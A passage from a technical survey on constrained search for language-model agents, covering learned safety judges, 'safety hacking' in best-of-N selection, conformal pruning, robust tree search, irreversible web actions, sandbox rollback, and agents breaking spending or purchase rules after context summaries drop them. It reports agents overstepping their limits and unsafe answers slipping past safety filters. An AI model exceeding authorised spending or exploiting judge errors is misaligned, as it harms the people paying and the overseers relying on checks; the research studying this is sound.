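| GPT-3.5 | 31.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.1 | 9.8 | 14.6 | 6.3 |

LCO was the safest method on two agents and tied with a simpler one on the other two. The size of its effect is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives much lower rates for what appears to be the same test (2.1 per cent instead of 7.0 for GPT-3.5, and 0.7 instead of 7.0 for GPT-4). In that table, listing the constraints without running the search lowered GPT-4's rate to 2.1 per cent, so writing the constraints may account for most of the benefit. When the search considered three candidates per step, LCO used nearly five times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

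A test by Wan and colleagues suggests that LCO is sensitive to the quality of the constraints, although they argue that it is not very sensitive. They measured how often posts by a GPT-3.5 agent became more toxic over repeated revisions. This happened in 55.7 per cent of runs without constraints. Constraints from Qwen lowered the rate only slightly, to 52.4 per cent, while constraints from Llama lowered it by about a third, to 36.4 per cent.

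Nobody checks whether LCO's list of constraints is complete. If the model omits the rule that the travel agent must ask before buying a non-refundable ticket, the instructions will not include it and the judge may also miss it. The expert review that Yang and colleagues use for robot rules would help, but LCO writes a new list for every task, so experts would have to review each one.

### Hard only relative to the judge

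A separate line of work turns learned judgements into explicit inequalities. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, train on texts with labels of "safe" or "unsafe" and learn a safe region in a language model's internal representations. A text counts as safe if its features $f$ satisfy

$$\phi_k^{\top}f\le\xi_k\quad\text{for every } k,$$

where the weights $\phi_k$ and threshold $\xi_k$ define the $k$-th learned constraint. If a representation falls outside the region, the method moves it back with as small a change as possible, without searching over answers.

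Code can check these inequalities exactly, but the region they define is learned in training. It classified about 91 per cent of held-out texts correctly with two of the language models and 84 per cent with the third. A system that enforced every inequality perfectly would still make those classification errors.

The same applies to any search with a learned judge. Let $\hat{C}$ be the cost that the judge assigns and $C$ the actual harm, with a limit of $d$ on both. If the search never returns anything with $\hat{C}>d$, then

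$$\mathbb{P}(C>d)=\mathbb{P}(C>d\ \text{and}\ \hat{C}\le d).$$

All the remaining violations are cases that the judge approved by mistake. More search cannot remove them unless it also improves the judge.

Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge approves every harmless answer and 5 per cent of the harmful ones. If the system returns approved answers at random, about 2 per cent of them are harmful, even though the judge detects no violations. A search can do worse because it favours high-scoring answers, including those that score well by mistake.

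Human labels provide an independent but usually partial check on the learned judge. In a test by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the action that people had marked as correct 92.5 per cent of the time. The wrong options included both overcautious and risky actions, so this figure does not measure how often the judge would approve something unsafe. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so in many cases $C$ has no exact value.

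A company can sometimes replace the agent's judgement with a list of hotels that staff have approved in advance. Code can then check every booking against the list, so the agent no longer has to decide which areas are safe. However, the agent cannot book a good hotel that nobody has reviewed.

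## Errors in the estimates that decide what is pruned

Code can check whether a hotel is on an approved list. Where no such list exists, the search has to estimate whether a branch respects the constraint. A *false pass* keeps a branch that breaks the constraint, so the agent may go on to violate it. A *false removal* prunes a branch that respects the constraint. False removals can reduce the agent's reward, and enough of them leave it with no plan at all.

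### Random error and bias

Part of an evaluator's error is random, so its score for the same branch varies between evaluations. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the standard deviation of this error by $\sqrt{n}$. The rest is bias, which all the scores share, so averaging does not remove errors such as consistently overlooking baggage fees.

Suppose the cost limit is $1,000 and a branch has a true cost of $1,200. If the estimates have normal random error with a standard deviation of $200, a single estimate falls below the limit with probability 0.16. Averaging four estimates lowers this to 0.02. Now suppose the evaluator also leaves out $300 in fees, so that its estimates centre on $900. A single estimate then falls below the limit with probability 0.69, and averaging sixteen raises this to 0.98.

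Some methods address only the random part of the error. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025), for instance, changes how a verifier is trained and used in tree search to reduce the variance of its scores. Bias often comes from the features an evaluator has learned to use. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to score reasoning steps often rely on shallow signs of consistency instead of the reasoning itself.

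The search itself can also bias the estimates. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree search that stores the whole distribution of returns for each action, because an average hides rare disasters. One version rounds every return to the nearest point on a fixed grid. If a planner stored trip costs on a grid with points 250 dollars apart, it would record a cost of 1,120 dollars as 1,000, and more simulations would not correct the error.

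Bias also matters more for a limit than for a reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every reward score does not change which answer scores highest. A cost limit, however, compares each estimate with a fixed number. If the limit is 1.0 and every estimate is 0.3 too low, the search still ranks branches correctly but accepts those that cost up to 1.3.

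### Why a larger search has more false passes

If ten unsafe branches each have a true cost of 1.2 and an independent random error as before, the probability that at least one passes is $1-(1-0.16)^{10}$, or about 0.82. A stricter threshold lowers this probability but also removes safe branches. The table includes a safe branch with a true cost of 0.9 for comparison.

| Rule | At least one of ten unsafe branches passes | The safe branch is removed |
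|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1.0, one score each | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Threshold 0.8, one score each | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Threshold 1.0, average of four scores | 0.21 | 0.16 |

When the errors are random, averaging four scores is therefore as safe as the stricter threshold and loses far fewer good branches. But no fixed margin works for searches of every size. With 100 unsafe branches, the probability that at least one falls below the 0.8 threshold is 0.90.

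Errors on neighbouring branches are often correlated. If ten trips use the same airline and the evaluator misreads that airline's fees, it makes the same error ten times. If the errors are identical, the chance of at least one false pass stays at 0.16, but when one branch falsely passes, all ten do, and comparing them does not reveal the error.

A false pass does harm only if the search chooses that branch, and the usual selection rules make this more likely. A planner that selects for low cost picks the branch with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of the ten unsafe branches' estimates averages about 0.89, well below both the true cost and the limit. A planner that selects for trip quality has a similar problem, because the extra spending that breaks the limit often pays for a better flight.

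### How selection magnifies an evaluator's mistakes

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analysed this effect for a simple procedure that samples $N$ answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned answer passed the safety model but is unsafe.

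Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled answer is a false pass and also has a higher reward score than any safe answer could get. One such sample is enough to displace every safe answer, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe answer returned})\ \ge\ 1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p=0.01$, the risk is at least 63 per cent for 100 samples and 99 per cent for 500. The safety model's average accuracy gives little protection, because even when $p is tiny, a large enough $N$ will almost certainly include one of the model's errors. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that the risk approaches certainty as $N$ grows whenever very high reward scores are sufficiently more common among false passes than among safe answers.

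One experiment measured the effect on 714 harmful prompts, with 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier decided which were unsafe. With one sample, 9.1 per cent of the returned answers were unsafe. With 256 samples, the figure rose to 13.4 per cent using the Beaver reward model but fell to 6.8 per cent using Skywork, although the answers and the filter's decisions were the same in both cases.

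The difference between Beaver and Skywork came from how the two reward models ranked unsafe answers that the filter had wrongly passed. In 1.6 per cent of cases with either model, no safe answer had passed the filter. In a further 11.7 per cent with Beaver and 5.3 per cent with Skywork, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one scored higher. Testing the safety filter alone would not reveal the effect of this ranking. A model also assigned the unsafe labels, so the absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison between the reward models.

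One way to limit the effect is to keep the final choice close to a random draw from the answers that passed. Wachi and colleagues prove that this caps the risk for any $N$, though it cannot remove answers that passed by mistake. It can also make poor use of a good reward model. With Skywork and 256 samples, their method returned unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, more often than taking the highest-scoring answer did.

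Their theorems require independent samples and so do not cover tree search. They suggest that a search which keeps steering towards high scores may magnify the errors more than independent sampling does, but they do not measure this. The suggestion is plausible because a false pass near the root can receive most of the later simulations and produce many descendants that inherit its error.

Measurements of searches over reasoning steps show that evaluator errors can cancel the benefit of searching, though they concern wrong answers instead of broken limits. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider one correct step among $n$ candidates. All the wrong steps have the same true quality, which is $\Delta$ below that of the correct one, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. For large $n$, the best-scoring wrong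 step gets a score about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ above its true quality. They conclude that search stops helping beyond

$$\hat{n}=1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates. A gap of $2.33\,\sigma$ allows 16 candidates, and a gap of $\sigma$ allows only two.

This formula marks roughly where the best wrong step starts to outscore the correct one on average. Past that point, if all the errors are random and equally large, taking the highest of $n$ scores still finds the correct step more often than picking one of the $n$ at random. Noise alone should therefore not make searching worse than not searching. A loss of accuracy would suggest that the scores are biased in favour of wrong steps.

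Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on 5,975 questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and up to 16 candidates per step. When the model's own confidence in its text was used as the score, the widest search left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. Llama's standard error was 3.4 points, so its drop could be partly chance. When a trained reward model scored the steps, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. Dalal and colleagues did not test wider searches, and within this range they did not observe the decline that the formula predicts for a good evaluator.

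False removals also do more harm as a search grows. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions without pruning. They counted the problems for which each method produced at least one correct solution. The table shows how many percentage points beam search was ahead or behind, for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics. In the last column, the training data contained no problems of the hardest level.

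| Verifier | Finished solutions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Hardest level, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts final success | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Predicts final success | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Scores each step | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Scores each step | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

In the settings that Yu and colleagues examined, 77 to 89 per cent of search failures occurred because the search generated a promising partial solution and then discarded it. Their measure favours repeated sampling, because a user would still have to pick out the one correct solution among 32. Even so, the results suggest a risk for any search that prunes on predicted cost, since the losses were largest on hard and unfamiliar problems, where an agent most needs to search.

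Stronger selection on a flawed score does not always reduce true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain selection methods, true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. A single amount of selection is therefore best, and a developer could look for it on tasks with trusted labels.

Another response is to make the evaluator's decisions less absolute. The method in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts each proposed reasoning step with a probability that depends on its scores, for up to five proposals, and then takes a vote among several finished solutions. It had higher average accuracy than the beam searches and voting methods it was compared with. It suits reasoning problems, where a vote can outweigh a bad step, but it doesn't suit bans, because a purchase that the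 evaluator rates as probably forbidden would still sometimes go through.

### A route-planning test of repeated scoring

In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated scoring repairs bad pruning. They generated 24 problems that involved finding the shortest tour of 50 cities, and solved each one exactly. At selected points along each tour, the language model Ministral-3-14B scored eight candidates for the next city. Half of these points were ordinary, and the rest were difficult choices where the best next city was not the nearest one.

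The table shows what happened to the best city when the search kept only the top four or top six candidates. The last row gives the values for random scores.

| Choices | Scores averaged | Average rank of best city | Removed, top 4 kept | Removed, top 6 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 4.64 | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary | 16 | 4.58 | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| Difficult | 1 | 5.11 | 57.5% | 43.7% |
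| Difficult | 16 | 5.11 | 64.4% | 39.1% |
| Random scores | – | 4.50 | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Averaging sixteen scores narrowed the gap between the best city's score and the top score, but it did not improve the best city's rank. The evaluator did about as well as chance on the ordinary choices and worse on the difficult ones, presumably because it favoured nearby cities. The mistakes accumulated along a route. Keeping the top four cities preserved the best city at every difficult choice in none of the 24 problems, and keeping the top six did so in only one.

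The test is strict in that it counts only the next city on the shortest tour as correct, even though another city might lead to a tour that is barely longer.

### How much bias a pruning rule can tolerate

Qian and colleagues model the problem by assuming that bias has a known bound. Let $\mu_a$ be the true value of candidate $a$ and $Y_a$ a score from the evaluator. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y_a]-\mu_a\,\big|\le L.$$

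After $n$ scores, the average is within $u(n)+L$ of the true value with high probability. The random part $u(n)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but $L$ stays the same.

Suppose the best candidate is better than another by $\Delta$. Bias can make the observed gap smaller or larger than the true one by up to $2L$, so the rule must delete a candidate only when the observed gap exceeds $2L$. With enough scores, the rule is therefore guaranteed to delete the worse candidate safely only if $\Delta>4L$. If $\Delta\le 2L$, no method can reliably tell which candidate is better, because bias could give both the same average score. Between $2L$ and $4L$, the theory neither guarantees a reliable choice nor rules one out.

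For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 100 with a bias of at most 5 points in either direction. Two branches with true values of 60 and 52 could both average 56, however often the evaluator scores them. Average scores must differ by more than 10 points to establish which branch is better, and bias can shrink the true gap by up to 10 points, so a safe deletion is guaranteed to be possible only when the true gap is above 20 points.

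Qian and colleagues also simulated the rule with 20 candidates and 5,000 scores per candidate. The rule deleted all the inferior candidates when $L$ was 0.15 of the gap and none when $L$ was 0.25, and it never deleted the best one. In practice, language models don't score a branch 5,000 times and $L$ is unknown, so the deployed method sets its threshold in another way.

### Calibrating the threshold on held-out tasks

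PAC-CF (Probably Approximately Correct Conformal Filtering) prunes by the size of the score gap instead of by rank. Its name refers to conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the ranks of past errors and needs no assumption about their distribution. The procedure is:

1. Run the original search without PAC-CF on held-out tasks, and record the average of four scores for every candidate.
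2. After each run, use a trusted check to label the candidates that led to a solution as valid.
3. At every decision with a valid candidate, subtract the best valid candidate's score from the highest score of all.
4. Keep the largest such gap from each task.
5. Sort the gaps from 60 tasks and use the 58th smallest as the threshold $\tau$.
6. On new tasks, prune only those candidates that score more than $\tau$ below the leader.

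Qian and colleagues illustrate this with Game24, a puzzle in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and the evaluator gives three possible moves scores of 82, 80 and 76, but only the move scored 76 leads to a solution. A search that keeps only the top two moves prunes that one. PAC-CF keeps it if $\tau$ is at least 6.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If a new task resembles the 60 calibration tasks, its largest gap is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 58th smallest calibration gap is at most $3/61$, or 4.9 per cent. The argument uses each task's largest gap because a search makes many pruning decisions, and a single bad one can remove the only solution.

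The scores were so unreliable that in Game24, PAC-CF had to set its pruning threshold 20 to 50 points below the leading candidate's score on a 100-point scale, depending on the search algorithm. When Ministral-3-14B replaced the original evaluator, the gap rose to 45 to 85 points. The threshold therefore has to be recalibrated whenever the evaluator, search algorithm or type of task changes.

### What PAC-CF saved

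Qian and colleagues added PAC-CF to five search algorithms, including LATS, and tested them on Game24, block-stacking problems and GTA, a set of tool-use tasks. Each task had a budget of 100 to 500 requests to the model. On average, PAC-CF cut requests by 6 to 9 per cent and tokens by 7 to 10 per cent. The table gives the change in task score, in percentage points, and the cut in requests for runs that finished within the budget.

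| Tasks | Score, budget 100 | Score, budget 500 | Requests saved, budget 100 | Requests saved, budget 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | −1.0 | −1.8 | 10.7% | 12.8% |
| Block stacking | +3.0 | +1.2 | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | +1.2 | +1.2 | 8.3% | 11.0% |

The savings are modest, and there is a small but statistically clear loss on Game24 at the larger budget. Most of the gain in score came from one algorithm, ToolTree, which already pruned by rank. Replacing its rank-based pruning with PAC-CF raised its average score by 4.4 points. The average change in score across the other four algorithms went from +0.3 points at the smallest budget to −0.9 at the largest.

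In the tests with Ministral-3-14B, Qian and colleagues loosened the protection by lowering its target from 95 to 90 per cent. On block stacking with the largest budget, this reduced requests by 22 per cent but lowered the success rate by 7.8 points.

### What the guarantee protects

PAC-CF guarantees, with at least 95 per cent probability, that a valid candidate survives every decision at which the original search had one. The guarantee covers only the path that the original search would have taken, and once pruning changes that path, the search reaches decisions that the calibration did not cover. In practice, valid candidates usually survived there too. With a budget of 100 requests, at least one survived throughout in 461 of 473 Game24 runs and 494 of 495 block-stacking runs.

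PAC-CF's guarantee limits false removals but not false passes. It counts a candidate as valid if the candidate can lead to a solution. PAC-CF never removes the highest-scoring candidate, so an unapproved purchase stays in the tree if the evaluator scores it highest. A looser threshold makes the guarantee easier to meet, but a limit on cost needs a stricter threshold.

A safety version would have to reverse the calibration. For each held-out task, a trusted check would label the branches that break the limit, and the developer would record the lowest estimated cost among them. With 60 tasks, the search would then prune every branch whose estimate is at or above the third-lowest recorded value. By the same counting argument, an unsafe branch on the path of the unpruned search would pass in at most 4.9 per cent of new tasks. This would be a chance constraint. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent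 would require at least 999 labelled tasks, and no finite number would lower it to zero.

### Errors in the predicted next state

When a language model predicts the result of each action, as it must for payments that the search cannot try out, the evaluator scores predicted pages. Its estimate can then be wrong even if it reads the page correctly, because the real page may differ. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) distinguishes the agent's predicted next state from the actual one and notes that errors at successive steps need not be independent, because a wrong prediction can influence later decisions.

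If each of 20 predictions were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all 20 would be right in only 36 per cent of runs. Real errors are likely to cluster. If the travel agent's model wrongly records a fare as refundable, every later page in that branch will tend to be consistent with that error. Running more simulations of the branch repeats the mistake, much as the networks in C-MCTS's ensemble could all learn the same error from one inaccurate simulator.

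Many prediction errors are harmless, such as a wrong guess about the layout of a results page, but a wrong guess about the fare conditions affects the budget. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) argues that the errors that predict planning quality are those relevant to the decision. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports, in a review of related work, that total prediction error correlates only weakly with plan quality, while error on decision-relevant variables correlates strongly. For the travel agent, those variables include the price, the fare conditions and the traveller's approval. Predictions with high overall accuracy can still be frequently wrong about any of these.

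The same review describes findings that language models choose the right action far more often when they see the true outcome of each option, but that noisy predictions make their choices worse. It also reports that planning with a prompted world model can do worse than planning without simulation.

### Robust search with deterministic bounds

Robust planning, which Dam and colleagues also use, compares actions by their worst result across a set of possible models and chooses the best. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) presents a robust tree search called CAR-MCTS. Given the set of models, its bounds hold with certainty whenever the search stops, whereas most guarantees for sampled searches hold only with high probability.

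The method keeps account of the futures it has not sampled. Let $H$ be the number of remaining steps, and let $m$ be the sum, over those steps, of the probability that a run is still inside the sampled tree. CAR-MCTS uses the smallest $m$ that any model in the set allows. If rewards per step lie between $r_{\min}\le 0$ and $r_{\max}\ge 0$, the true worst-case value $V$ of a policy and the value $\hat{V}$ computed from the tree satisfy

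$$r_{\min}\,(H-m)\ \le\ V-\hat{V}\ \le\ r_{\max}\,(H-m).$$

With ten steps left, rewards between 0 and 1, and $m=9.4$, the unsampled futures can add at most 0.6. If $\hat{V}$ is 7.0, the true value lies between 7.0 and 7.6. CAR-MCTS computes similar bounds for the best plan after each action and prunes any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound, so it cannot prune the best action. If the search runs out of simulations before one action is clearly best, it returns the action with the highest computed value, along with its bounds.

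Massas and Indelman tested CAR-MCTS on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent may slip into a hole. The true probability of slipping was 0.05, and the planner's model overstated it by varying amounts. When planning 11 steps ahead, CAR-MCTS kept nearly its full return with an assumed probability of up to 0.5, while the returns of ordinary UCT and the robust search by Dam and colleagues fell sharply. At 0.6, the return of CAR-MCTS also fell, because the set of possible models was so wide that the planner became too cautious. With a million states, CAR-MCTS took 5 to 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 11.6 seconds for the search by Dam and colleagues.

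In this test, Massas and Indelman adjusted the size of the set to match the error in the model, which a developer who does not know the error cannot do. If the true model lies outside the set, the bounds may be false, and the developer cannot tell this from the calculation. A wider set is more likely to include the true model, but it pushes the planner towards the excessive caution seen at 0.6. CAR-MCTS removes the uncertainty that comes from limited sampling, but the developer must still decide which models to include.

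CAR-MCTS would also be hard to apply to a language model agent. It requires the total probability of the outcomes it has sampled, which a model that only writes a plausible next page does not provide. Its bounds on the best plan require the search to consider every available action at each node it expands, which is impossible when actions are free text.

The published bounds concern reward. A planner could treat cost as negative reward and keep only actions whose worst-case expected cost is within the limit, but this would limit only the average. Sets like those in the Frozen Lake tests can be too pessimistic for a limit on every run, because they restrict how much probability may move between outcomes but not necessarily where it moves. If 5 per cent may move to any state, every action has at least a 5 per cent chance of disaster in the worst case, so a per-run limit would forbid them all.

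## How violations get past a constrained search

A search can score every branch correctly and still end in a violation. Suppose the travel agent's search returns a 920-dollar plan with no unapproved tickets, but the company's card shows charges of 1,320 dollars. The extra 400 dollars paid for a ticket on a branch that the search later abandoned. *Constraint leakage* here means a violation that reaches the outcome although the search's own accounts show the constraint as met. If $\hat{C}$ is the cost that the search recorded and $C$ is the real cost, a spending cap $d$ has leaked when

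$$\hat{C}\le d<C.$$

The phrase is not a standard term, and researchers study most causes of leakage under other names. An evaluator that underestimates costs can cause leakage, but so can faults in the software around the search, which a better evaluator would not fix. A limit that holds only on average is a different problem, because it explicitly allows some runs to exceed the cap.

### Searching on the live site

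A web agent that expands its search tree by clicking on the real site carries out every action it tries. Abandoning a branch afterwards does not undo actions already taken on it, such as sending an email or paying for a flight.

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) point out in *WebOperator* that earlier tree searches for web agents, including LATS, assumed that every action was reversible. Their system scores proposed actions before executing them and tries to postpone "destructive" actions, which permanently change data on the server or in the browser.

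WebOperator tests each action twice. Before execution, it flags a click on a button as possibly destructive unless the label suggests something harmless, such as "back" or "search". It also flags pressing Enter in a form, but not clicking a link. After execution, it inspects the network traffic. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. If the traffic confirms that the action was destructive, WebOperator discards every earlier state and makes the current page the new root of the tree.

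Only about 37 per cent of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive. The rest were false alarms, which only delay harmless actions. Missing a destructive action is more serious, and the published rules would allow some through. The first test treats every action as safe if the user is not logged in, so it would let a guest buy a ticket. The network test would detect the purchase only after the payment, which is too late to enforce a ban, although it would still stop the search from returning to outdated pages.

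WebOperator also checks that it can return to an earlier page before it does so. It opens a parallel tab and jumps to the nearest checkpoint, which is a page with its own address that looks the same after a refresh. It then replays the remaining steps, checking before each one that the button or field it needs still exists, with the same label and surroundings. If anything has changed, it closes the parallel tab and chooses a different action. This protects the original tab, but both tabs use the same server. If the path includes a purchase that both tests missed, the replay could buy the ticket again.

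With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6 per cent of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, compared with 37.2 per cent for the best earlier tree search using the same model. Dihan and colleagues also added the components one at a time on a subset of 155 tasks. Plain tree search completed 51.6 per cent, and adding checkpoints and the handling of destructive actions did not change that. Better rules for choosing the next action raised the rate to 58.7 per cent, and replay in a parallel tab raised it to 60.0 per cent. These figures measure completed tasks and do not count unwanted purchases or messages.

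A simpler remedy for the travel agent is to give the search no means of paying. During planning, it would have tools that read fares and a simulated payment that stays inside the program. Separate software would hold the card details and act only on the finished plan, after checking the current price and the traveller's approval.

### What a snapshot can restore

Another approach is to let the agent act and then undo the results. In *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. To save a state, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes, puts an empty layer on top and keeps a paused copy of the agent's process. To restore that state, it switches back to the saved file layers and starts a new process from the paused copy.

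DeltaBox restores a saved state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. Saving a state takes about 11 milliseconds, but the search doesn't have to wait because DeltaBox does this while the language model is generating its next response. In tests of MCTS on programming tasks, saving and restoring states took 1 to 2 per cent of the total time, compared with 39 to 51 per cent for the existing systems. Snapshots this fast make it practical for a search to delete files or install software on one branch and start the next branch from a clean copy.

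Restoring the sandbox leaves an airline booking in place because the booking records are on the airline's computers, and the sandbox has no copy of them and no authority to overwrite them. Dong and colleagues say that DeltaBox does not undo remote changes, and that undoing changes such as database writes requires cooperation from outside the sandbox.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to some remote services. It routes the agent's requests through a proxy, which prepares a compensating action for each request it supports. The prototype covers SQL databases. It saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. A rollback applies the compensating actions in reverse order and then restores the local files and processes. In a test with 50 database tasks, this added 3 per cent to the completion time.

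Planarian's most useful feature for a hard constraint may be that it rejects any request it cannot reverse instead of running it. This would stop every branch from buying a non-refundable ticket, but it would also block the final purchase, so the company would need a separate channel for that. If the search forks into parallel branches, Planarian cuts the new branches off from any remote service that cannot keep a separate version of its data for each one.

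A compensating action also doesn't fully undo the original one. Someone may read an email before the correction arrives, and a hotel may charge for a cancellation. If the chosen trip costs 920 dollars and the search cancelled two other hotels at 50 dollars each, the company pays 1,020 dollars even though no single branch exceeded the cap. The agent has to count these fees against the budget for the whole run.

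### Rules that drop out of the context

A language model may also lose the rule during a long task. When the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once, the software around the agent replaces the older part with a summary, which developers call *compaction*. If the summary omits the ticket rule, the model proposes purchases without taking the rule into account. A judge that reads the same summary will not flag a violation, so the search's records show none.

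Several experiments from 2026 examine this problem. Their agents worked along a single path and were not running tree search.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries lose rules. In its tests, frontier models worked on long programming tasks under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real users' sessions with coding agents, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions on how to work and what not to do as they were to drop descriptions of what to build.

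Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in the conversation. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting the conversation earlier or later made no measurable difference to task scores, so a developer who watches only those scores could fail to notice that a rule was lost.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do after such a loss. Each test stated a rule, continued with harmless work and then requested something the rule forbade. Code checked the agent's tool call for a violation. Each of seven models attempted nine tasks three times under every condition. When agents could see the whole conversation, none broke a rule. After the conversation was summarised once, 30 per cent of runs broke a rule, ranging from 0 to 59 per cent across models. For a rule against purchases above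 100 dollars, the violation rate rose by 43 percentage points.

A language model judge also checked whether the rule survived in the summaries for five of the models. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it, and in 38 per cent of the 315 cases where the summary omitted it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the overall violation rate may be higher than in systems that allow longer ones.

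In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the rules from the summaries, which isolates the effect of losing them. They tested five models in simulated office and technical work, where every task could be completed within the rules. The table shows results from six kinds of work, with 300 runs in each row.

| Rules visible to the agent | Forbidden action available | Runs with a violation |
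|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55.0% |

Across ten further kinds of work, agents committed violations in 62 per cent of runs without the rules and in none with them. In one of these, buying from suppliers, agents that had lost the rule against placing a binding order placed one in 80 per cent of runs. For four of the ten, Ying and colleagues also tested summaries that kept the rules. Violations occurred in 0 per cent of those runs, compared with 87 per cent when the summaries left the rules out, so the missing rules, rather than summarizing itself, caused the violations. The 87 per cent comes from the four kinds of work with the highest violation rates, and it does not show how often a normal summary would omit a rule.

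Models may also fail to follow a rule that remains in the conversation. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), agents read eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session and later had to write a report that tested all eight. The study ran 4,416 trials with 12 models and requested the report at points from turn 5 to turn 25. The main condition also added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 irrelevant tools.

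Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16, but the model always followed a rule to include an incident number. Gamage suggests that each answer containing the number reinforces the requirement, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing in the conversation to reinforce it. Of the four models with detailed results for each rule, three showed a similar difference and Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected. It is unclear whether compliance with a ban on purchases would fall in the same way as compliance with this formatting rule.

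Tree search may have the same problem, since it can also rely on summaries. WebOperator gives the model short summaries of recent steps instead of the full pages. If a summary near the root omits a fare condition, every branch below it starts without that information.

Chen put the rule's exact wording back after every summary, using only about 47 tokens, and violations fell to 0 per cent. Agents still completed 99 per cent of similar requests that the rules allowed. Gamage likewise recommends repeating the rules before compliance declines. But agents sometimes break a rule they can see (9.3 per cent in the table). The travel agent should have the ticket rule in its context so that it proposes suitable trips, and the payment software should check the rule regardless of what the context contains.

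### When no allowed action remains

Pruning can leave the search with no options. A fallback rule then determines what happens, though it often receives much less attention than the main algorithm. The table compares the fallback rules of several systems and what each would mean for a travel agent whose options all cost more than 1,000 dollars.

| Fallback | Systems | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
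| Choose at random | Blocking baseline tested by Lee and colleagues | Buys any of the trips |
| Choose the lowest cost or risk | CC-POMCP, T-UCT, ConstrainedZero | Buys the cheapest trip, still above the cap |
| Choose the highest score | RAMCP, WebOperator | Buys the trip it rates best |
| Test the rejected options again, by another rule | Constraints-of-Thought | May buy a trip it has already rejected |
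| Do nothing | Zhitnikov and Indelman's search | Buys nothing |

WebOperator's rule makes sense for its purpose, since many web tasks require a destructive action, meaning a permanent change such as publishing a post. When no safe action remains, the system usually executes the highest-scoring destructive action. It does not check whether the user has permitted that action, so a company would have to add a separate test for permission.

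Choosing the least bad option is reasonable for a fixed-wing drone, which has to keep moving to stay in the air, but a language model agent arranging travel can nearly always stop. This rule also lets violations through if the software changes the limit to fit the action, as ConstrainedZero does when it raises its risk threshold. A log that records only whether the action passed would not show the violation, so it should also record the original limit.

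An agent whose bad action is blocked may still have no way to finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* reports tests of two language models on simulated airline and retail tasks, in which a safety layer intercepted up to 94 per cent of actions that broke the rules, but the agent rarely went on to complete the task safely.

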